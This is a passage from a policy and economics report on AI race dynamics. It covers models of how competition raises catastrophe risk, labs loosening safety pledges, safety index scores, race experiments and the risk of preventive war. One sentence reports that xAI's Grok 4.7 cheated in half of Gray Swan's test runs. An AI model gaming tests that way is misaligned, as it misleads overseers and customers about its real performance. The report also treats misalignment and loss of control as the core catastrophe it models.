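The EU can also affect the race between the United States and China, for instance through its influence over ASML's sales of lithography machines. Helping China catch up might make it more patient, and holding it back might make it give up, but a small push either way could leave it in the most dangerous position. Stafford and colleagues advise outsiders against relying on such pushes and suggest that reducing enmity may work better, because in their model lower enmity never increases the risk of disaster.

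## How much risk a race could add, in models of timing and hazard

Most of the models so far leave out timing. They explain why rivals take too much risk, but not how much safer anyone would be if a laboratory with a nearly finished AI system waited another three months, which the laboratory has to judge. Gan's model of competing laboratories includes timing. In its main example, racing raises the probability of catastrophe from 6% to 75%. The 75% is an assumption taken from elsewhere, so the model is better at explaining the gap between the two figures than at predicting either of them.

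### A takeoff measured in months

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, a point somewhat beyond AGI. Each laboratory divides its compute among serving customers, capability research (which trains stronger models) and safety research. At full speed, 50% goes to capability research and 5% to safety, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Progress accelerates because compute doubles every six months and stronger models help with the research, so the first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half only 3.

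The danger, which Gan interprets as misalignment, has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it accumulates month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown, and it accumulates with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both hazards, for current models and all later ones. In the main example, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been.

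The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Gan assumes that three quarters of this hazard comes in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff, when capability rises fastest.

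A laboratory that slows down therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months running dangerous models. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay, so a V of 1% means a reduction of 0.01.

### When a laboratory would accept another month

Suppose there are N identical laboratories. Each produces 1/N of the total hazard, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. One of them considers delaying by a month while the others carry on:

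- Only its own models become safer, so total hazard falls by V/N.
- Everything it hopes to earn arrives a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate.
- It becomes less likely to win the prize, meaning the extra profit that goes to whichever laboratory ends up as the commercial leader. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ. From a level start, a month's delay therefore cuts its chance of winning by a fraction of about κ(N − 1)/N. If the prize makes up a share π of what the laboratories stand to gain, this costs κ(N − 1)π/N.

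The laboratory accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the condition

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A common rule would delay every laboratory by one month. All the models would become safer, so the hazard would fall by the full V, and no laboratory's chance of winning the prize would change. The condition simplifies to V ≥ r.

In the main example there are three laboratories, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 7.5% and π is one half. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least about 8.3%, whereas under a common rule 0.25% is enough. The 8.3% consists of 0.25% for discounting, 0.5% because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and 7.5% for the contest over the prize. If a month of delay cut cumulative hazard by 5%, the benefit to the industry as a whole would be twenty times the loss from waiting,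 but no laboratory would delay alone.

The contest can have this effect without being winner-takes-all. With κ at 7.5%, a laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three were level. However, Gan did not measure κ. The paper assumes that racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research and uses the κ that would make them do so. The contest's large share of the 8.3% follows mostly from that assumption.

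### What racing adds

Gan's main results are these:

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
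| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing adds 69 percentage points of risk compared with an unlimited common rule. But that rule is extreme, since it stops nearly all capability research for years. It has to be this strict because growing compute offsets much of any cut. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the takeoff by only four months. The rule limited to a year's delay seems much more realistic and removes 28 points. The remaining 39 months of delay remove another 41 points, less than half as much per month.

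Gan's common rule is also the one that would be best for the laboratories jointly, but not necessarily for everyone else. It leaves out what the public would gain from having better AI sooner and what the public would lose in a catastrophe.

The contest and the shared hazard make each other worse. The risk falls to 12% without a prize for speed, and to 33% if the laboratories still compete for the prize but each counts all of the hazard it adds. Eliminating either force alone removes most of the risk, because a laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard in effect triples the weight it gives to every private gain from speed.

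Adding a fourth laboratory raises the required value of a month from 8.3% to 10.6%. Gan assumes here that the total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many laboratories share it. If each new laboratory instead added its own hazard, the others might slow down, but total risk would still rise in every case Gan calculated, up to five laboratories.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it also adds danger depends on how many firms there are. According to the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because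 each can then work on both speed and safety. Limiting every firm's compute could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms.

If only one of the three laboratories in Gan's model cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under a common rule. Most of this fall comes from the first laboratory's own slowdown. By Gan's formulas, the risk would have fallen to 61% even if the other two had not reacted, because a third of the hazard came from the laboratory that slowed.

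Rivals might not slow down in response to a little restraint. In a close race, they do so only if the prize is more than three times the rest of a laboratory's value. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. According to the University of Chicago Harris School's account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, however, a firm that convincingly commits to more caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. Both results depend on untested assumptions about the prize.

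In Gan's model, full publication would lower the risk to 6%, as the common rule does. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. Each laboratory's research would also make everyone's models more dangerous, so each would have reason to consider all the hazard it added. In practice, as Gan acknowledges, publication comes with delays, leaves some research private and reaches foreign rivals. The model also leaves out misuse, which full publication could make much easier.

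Requiring more safety research would lower the risk much less than also limiting speed. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, racing laboratories would put all the rest into capability research and leave nothing for customers. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set their speed. Gan expects the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 not to slow the race, because it covers safety checks but not speed.

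### What the numbers rest on

The 75%, the 18 months and the three companies are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also partly assumes the benefit of delay. The same example estimates that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors measured each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and sets the productivity of safety research to match that estimate. The 6% therefore depends on the assumption that a year of safety work would nearly halve the risk.

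Gan repeats the calculation with a full-speed risk of 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Racing then carries a 25% risk, compared with 3.8% under a common rule, so it adds 21 percentage points instead of the earlier 69 but still multiplies the risk more than sixfold. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay if it cuts cumulative hazard by 1.7%, about seven times the cut required under a common rule.

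Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Those figures are not for a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future. But if the full-speed risk were as low as 10%, the model would no longer work as designed. A month of delay would be worth 0.63% to laboratories that spend half their compute on capability research, less than the 0.75% needed to cover discounting and the uncounted hazard. Even with no prize to compete for, they would then go faster than Gan assumes.

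Delay can also be useless or harmful. In the main example, a racing laboratory that waits another month gains enough safety knowledge to lower cumulative hazard by 10.8%, but the extra month of exposure to its models raises it by 2.6%. If the full-speed takeoff lasted 9 months instead of 18, the extra exposure would raise it by 6.4%. If safety research produced no knowledge, waiting would only add exposure, and even a common rule would not slow the laboratories down. The same is true if all the danger comes from models already in use and is the same at every level of capability.

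But the model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, on the grounds that a very capable AI still under human control could help to align its successors. If the danger continued, racing would look worse, because racers would reach the end of the takeoff with less safety knowledge.

### Whether a greater danger would stop the race

In Gan's model, labs that expect a larger risk of catastrophe have more reason to slow down. In Tan's model, however, a worse catastrophe deters nobody once a race is under way. Tan describes a "suicide region" in which both sides would deploy AGI even though they expect to be worse off for it.

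Suppose that AGI costs 1 to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe in which each side loses 20. The winner takes the whole prize. Without a rival, deploying is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 6.25, because an 80% chance of the prize has to cover the cost of 1 and an expected loss of 4. But a side that expects its rival to deploy faces the expected loss of 4 anyway, so it does better to go first whenever the prize is worth more than 1.25. With a prize of 3, for example, it expects to lose 2.6 by leading and 4 by following.

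Between 1.25 and 6.25, then, both sides rush even though each expects to lose by it. This suicide region would grow if the catastrophe were twice as bad, because the upper limit would rise to 11.25 while the lower one stayed the same. Under nuclear deterrence, a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to avoid the war, but in Tan's model a side that refrains from rushing does not avoid the catastrophe. Sharing the prize does help, and in this example the suicide region disappears if the follower gets about 44% of it.

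According to the University of Chicago Harris School, the firms that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study can also end up racing for an AGI with negative expected value, for much the same reason.

Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that a high enough risk rules out constant racing. In their model, each of the two firms picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for the progress of safety research, rises at a steady speed g. While the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, there is a hazard λ of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. (λ can rise with the distance from the threshold, but the results are easiest to follow if it is constant.)

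A firm's profits grow at a rate α for each unit of capability it gains, and shrink at a rate β for each unit its rival gains. A firm that races gains capability faster by 1 − g than one that keeps to the threshold. If both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. A firm that gives up racing while its rival continues loses the larger amount (1 − g)α. There are three cases:

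- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth is worth the danger even when both race, so they will not keep to the threshold for good.
- If λ is between the two amounts, both racing and both keeping to the threshold are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, a firm in the lead does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does. Constant racing is then no longer an equilibrium.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are hazards of 0.5 and 1 per unit of time.

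Fudenberg and Koh's model differs from Tan's mainly in what happens when somebody waits. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, so waiting protects nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's, only the most capable firm creates danger. When it slows down, the danger to everyone falls, and safety research advances while the rival catches up. The follower also keeps earning profits, whereas in Tan's model it gets almost nothing. Roussel and colleagues, who allow the frontrunner to pause unilaterally, also assume that restraint can reduce the danger, because a side that pauses might still win with a safe AI.

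For most of a race, Fudenberg and Koh's assumption about waiting seems more realistic. Developers build capability gradually, and a leader that holds back its next model postpones the danger from it. Tan's model better fits the last days of a race, when a government believes that its rival is about to deploy whatever anyone else does. Fudenberg and Koh's firms hold back because of the hazard they believe in, so firms that wrongly thought it was low would race.

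Firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, and how much this matters depends on the hazard. At low hazard, firms cannot keep to the threshold, and at high hazard they can, however long the delay before deployment. At intermediate hazard, they can keep to it only if the delay is short, so an outside evaluator who reported on unreleased models could make restraint possible in some cases where it would otherwise fail.

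In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop only once and for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, neither ever stops in some equilibria, and disaster is certain. The same happens in every equilibrium if each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be irrational and never stop. Faster detection does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait until the other has stopped. The United States and China have little trust in each other and cannot easily see into each other's laboratories, so these results are a reason not to rely on fear of catastrophe alone to make them stop.

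### A rival in another country

The laboratories in Gan's main model are all in one country, and no foreign developer gains while they wait. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country that is six months behind the first. The AI Futures Project suggested that such a follower would need about 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than six months because the follower gets much of its progress from the leader's discoveries and has less to learn from them as the gap closes. The two figures are consistent only if those discoveries supply about 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

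The leader can therefore slow down somewhat and keep its lead, but not as much as the strictest rule requires. It can stay ahead indefinitely if it uses at least about 0.86% of its compute for capability research. If it used 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. The common rule that lowers the risk to 6% allows only 0.06%, so the leader would be overtaken even sooner. The rule limited to a year's delay allows 7.7%, so the leader would stay ahead.

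In this model, the global probability of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do. The follower's cooperation therefore adds little over the first year. It helps mainly by allowing a longer pause, and a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%. These figures are not comparable with the 47% above, which is for a steady slowdown rather than a pause.

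That 7% depends almost entirely on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes, for example by some defensive intervention. If the follower's programme remains dangerous until it finishes too, the risk after the same 24-month pause is 79%. Gan also assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. Very little is known about either point, so we can't use the model to determine whether a long joint pause would remove most of the risk or hardly any.

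Rules that make one country's AI safer can raise the global risk if the other country keeps racing. This happens in the model with a ceiling on monthly risk, because the ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff. The follower can then catch up at a point when both have very capable and dangerous AI. Rules that spread the delay over the whole takeoff avoid this problem.

A joint pause also becomes harder to keep as time passes. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumed research would catch up faster, in 12 months at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The shorter this warning time, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, that point would come after 32 months,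 and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth making.

Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration, so the 19-month figure is not a prediction. The effect of a smaller gap in compute is more informative. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up from six months behind, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

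## Whether competition has already weakened safety practice

The models of racing predict that developers under pressure from rivals will take fewer precautions. A company that lowers a safety standard may have learned that the standard was useless, so the change alone does not confirm this prediction. The evidence is stronger if the change follows a rival's move or the company itself blames competition, and if nothing the company has learned about the risk explains the change. By that test, competition has weakened the safety commitments of the leading American developers. There is less evidence that it has weakened their safety practices, partly because outsiders see so little of them. Most of the pressure seems to come from other American companies rather than from China.

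### Faster testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangers. Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests with fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM quoted one tester in *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

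It is unclear which rivals OpenAI had in mind. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* and City AM name Google, Meta and xAI, all American companies. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) names the Chinese company DeepSeek. These articles appear to draw on the same eight people, so they are not independent evidence.

OpenAI gave a more technical explanation for its faster tests. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the newspaper report, said that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI said it had therefore built automated tests that could keep up, and that it still used slower "deep dives" by experts to check that those tests measured the right things. This defence is reasonable if each new model is only a small step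 beyond one that OpenAI has already tested. But competition is presumably one reason OpenAI releases models so often, so the explanation does not rule out competition as a cause of the faster tests.

### A clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches "High" capability in one of them, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before deploying it. A model with High capability in biology, for example, could help a novice create a known biological threat.

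Under the 2025 version, if another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It would first have to confirm rigorously what the rival had done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI argues that a careless release elsewhere raises the risk to the world and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that risk.

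This reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If terrorists can get the same help from an unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards protect hardly anyone. The reasoning is much weaker for misalignment, because a second badly controlled system adds its own danger to that of the first. If two companies both keep the promise to remain more protective than their competitors, they cannot endlessly undercut each other. However, a third company without such a promise could lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

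The clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards, but it is evidence of weaker practice only if OpenAI uses it. The framework is still in force. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

Not every loosening of safety standards comes from competition. The same revision of OpenAI's framework removed persuasion from the risks it covers, and Fortune (2025) reported that this made testing models for their ability to spread disinformation voluntary. OpenAI attributed the change to new criteria for which risks to track and did not mention a rival.

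### Anthropic's promise to pause

The clearest case is Anthropic's decision on 24 February 2026 to drop a safety commitment, because the company openly gave competition as a reason. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause the development and deployment of its models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of danger.

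Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

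When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons:

- Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, which was too much to call the risk low but not enough to call it high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
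- Some of the protections might be impossible for one company to achieve. A RAND report judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic loosened its promise partly because it learned about the problems with testing. But a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous could also decide to wait, so competition is still needed to explain Anthropic's choice.

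The timing of the rewrite doesn't suggest a response to any one rival's move. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite says they had pushed for it for about a year, and that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected competitive pressure, but it concedes that the situation it fears, pausing alone while careless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen".

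Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe is doubtful. In Gan's model, a single laboratory that slows down sharply still lowers the overall risk. The claim holds only if Anthropic's frontier work prevents more harm than its models add. That may be true, but any developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can make the same argument.

Anthropic still makes some conditional promises about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If it has such a model and a clear lead, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that its lead is significant. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, it promises to match or exceed them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless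 rival, where race models suggest that restraint is hardest. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing". This gap could matter soon, because METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has already roughly doubled suggests that the company may be near the threshold, although the policy sets further conditions.

Anthropic's practices may have changed less than its promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) approvingly quotes another commentator's description of the change, which is that Anthropic "stopped pretending to have red lines" at which it would pause alone. If the company would never have paused, then dropping the promise did not make its practices less safe. The new policy requires regular public reports on risk and, in some circumstances, outside review of them.

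Anthropic had loosened its policy before, without blaming competitors. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard to exclude model theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees capable of it hardly affected the risk. It first put the standard into effect that same month, so its own release schedule may have mattered more than any rival's.

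According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have joined Anthropic in weakening or voiding pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of the four companies now make their pledges depend on competitors. The index's website quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel that graded the companies, as saying that they plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates Anthropic's position, because its policy requires it to explain publicly why the benefits of its models justify the risks.

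### American rivals and the argument from China

Anthropic's policy refers to "other frontier AI developers" in general, but its nearest competitors are American. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down on its own without regulation. American regulation would solve most of that problem if the main rivals were American, but not if they were Chinese.

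People cite China more often when arguing about what the government should do. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". An American safety law would set a common rule for American companies but would not bind Chinese ones, so opponents of regulation can argue that it would help China.

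Fear of China may weaken safety indirectly by making common rules harder to pass. Companies then cite the lack of such rules when they loosen their own policies. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for loosening its policy. It is hard to tell how much this fear contributes, because companies often oppose regulation anyway. It has not stopped all regulation, since California, New York and the EU now require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks.

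Rivalry between states may have had a more direct effect on military work. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned their bans on military uses of their models, according to the Future of Life Institute. They may have wanted to help their country compete, or simply to win the contracts. Anthropic kept some limits. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost a contract as a result.

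### How the developers compare

Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators for the index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. A score of 4.0 is an A, 2.0 is a C, and 0 is an F. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Developer | Bloc | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes |
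| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | EU | – | 0.33 | No |

Seven of the eight developers assessed in both editions scored lower in the second. This is weak evidence of decline, because the top three developers' scores barely changed and the institute had added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, that could easily lower a score. The large drops at xAI and DeepSeek are stronger evidence.

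The developers closest to winning the race have the best scores, which does not fit a simple account in which racing weakens safety. Laggards may cut more corners to catch up, rich companies may be able to afford more safety staff, or the index may partly reward disclosure. The four companies that Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists as not answering the institute's survey are also the bottom four. Answering the survey and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence are both indicators in the index, so a company could lose marks on both without running a less careful laboratory.

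None of the three Chinese companies has published a full safety framework. The experts thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. Mistral came last, although the EU has some of the strictest AI rules. Mistral's leaders tend to play down the dangers of frontier AI. Its chief executive doesn't believe in AGI, so the company's low score probably doesn't result from racing to build it.

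Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, but it was only a D+. Six of the nine companies failed. These grades show that the standard is low, but not that it has fallen.

### Signs of restraint

Developers have also held back models when doing so meant giving up sales. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance for as little as $50 a run. Anthropic restricted access to it and released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public in June 2026. A company that cared only about speed would have sold Mythos to everyone, but limiting who can use a model doesn't slow research on the next one. The restriction is therefore better evidence of care about misuse than of a slower race.

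Outside assessors now work inside two of the leading companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. These arrangements came too late to be included in the index, and they run counter to the retreat from pledges. If they make it harder for firms to hide new capabilities from each other, they might also ease the race, as Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests. However, the assessors can publish warnings but cannot stop a release.

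Competition can raise standards too. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own first framework, and that some companies later built similar filters against bioweapons. Customers also have reason to prefer an agent that doesn't delete other people's files, and a company that secures its model against theft also protects its trade secrets. But xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in half of Gray Swan's test runs, so customers evidently don't force every developer to fix even visible faults. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

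### How people behave in race games

Role-playing games let researchers watch people make choices that companies usually make in private. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game that three researchers ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The basic version has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. Each turn, the teams divide their research effort and choose at most two policies without knowing what the others will do. They can keep some choices secret.

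In simulation games, the companies usually ended up racing each other. Their players stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a low priority in private. Teams sometimes agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, usually after a government stepped in, but deception was common and trust was hard to maintain.

Players often had relevant expertise. In at least 10 sessions, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance. But the game starts from conditions that resemble a race, so races are unsurprising, and players who neglect safety risk only losing a game. The paper relies on the recollections of three people who also helped design the game and decided on the spot how safe a team's AI was. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and the paper describes its main findings with "often" or "generally" instead of giving counts.

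*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a more controlled test, in which 338 people recruited online played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, a player chose between Safe development, which advanced them one step, and Unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. A game lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of an experimental currency. Winners could then lose all their earnings to a setback. The chance of this grew with their share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

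With the 90% maximum, the rules imply that two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each over nine rounds, while two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7. Players in the 90% group still chose Unsafe often.

The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, the opponent's last move did predict them. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe.

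The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant and was not significant in another version of the analysis. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, each step of lead slightly increased the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

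Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so we don't know how many risks people would have taken without one. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a catastrophe from AGI would hurt others too. Executives with advisers and months to think may also behave differently from strangers in a short online game.

If developers do respond to each other in this way, one careless company could make the others less careful, even if they all understood the danger. But imitation can also spread caution. In the experiment, players were more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had chosen it. Anthropic has similarly promised to match the protections of careful competitors.

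## How a race could lead to war

Even if every AI system worked as its developers intended, a race to AGI could cause a catastrophe by leading nuclear-armed states to fight each other. A state might attack a rival to stop it from winning. Both sides might overestimate their own strength, or automated forces might leave leaders too little time to think. The race might also worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A war that starts for reasons other than AI, but that AI makes harder to avoid or contain, seems more likely than one that starts with an attack on a rival's AI project, though writers on the race have paid most attention to such an attack.

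### Striking before a rival wins

In a preventive attack, a state uses force to stop a rival from becoming too strong later. Karl Mueller's essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) lists data centres, chip factories, power stations, AI models and the people who build them as possible targets. The methods range from subtle sabotage and assassination to missile strikes.

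States have attacked or considered attacking other states' nuclear programmes for the same reason. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The United States considered striking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964, but decided against it. Neither target could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both could today.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI and judged the probability low in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a later RAND paper on the same question, which names four variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. A rough rule combines them. An attack looks worthwhile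 if

p × u × s × L > C,

where p is the chance that the rival would otherwise gain a lasting, decisive advantage, u is the chance that it would use this advantage to dominate the attacker, s is the chance that the attack prevents this, L is the loss from being dominated, and C is the expected cost of attacking.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 50%, u is 40% and s is 30%. The attack then avoids an expected loss of 6% of L. If it also carries a 10% chance of a nuclear war as bad as being dominated, it adds an expected loss of 10% of L, so attacking is not worth it. But if leaders become convinced that the rival is about to win (p = 90%) and would show no mercy (u = 80%), the avoided loss rises to about 22% of L, and attacking looks less bad than waiting, even though neither side's weapons have changed.

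*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) similarly reports that in RAND's exercises with a simulated AGI crisis, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures. Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because telling leaders how powerful AGI could be is honest and probably necessary, but also gives them more reason to strike.

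Most leaders probably consider p low at the moment. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over what looks like harmless activity. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. That strategy would fit China's official focus on applying AI widely, and it would make attacking American laboratories counterproductive.

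These reasons could weaken quickly. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly in an intelligence explosion, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. That seems plausible, since a state that already has AGI knows what it can do and may have new means of attack, while a state that is behind has to act on a forecast. If so, the leader, currently the United States, is the more likely attacker.

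### Whether AGI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A preventive attack would be most tempting if AGI could protect a country from nuclear retaliation, or seemed likely to give a rival that protection. Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to destroy an attacker's cities even after suffering a nuclear attack. AGI might undermine this ability by finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers, stopping missiles in flight, or breaking into the computers that control the weapons.

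The political scientist James Fearon, whose essay is also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks countermeasures would defeat all three, even if the defender had no AGI of its own.

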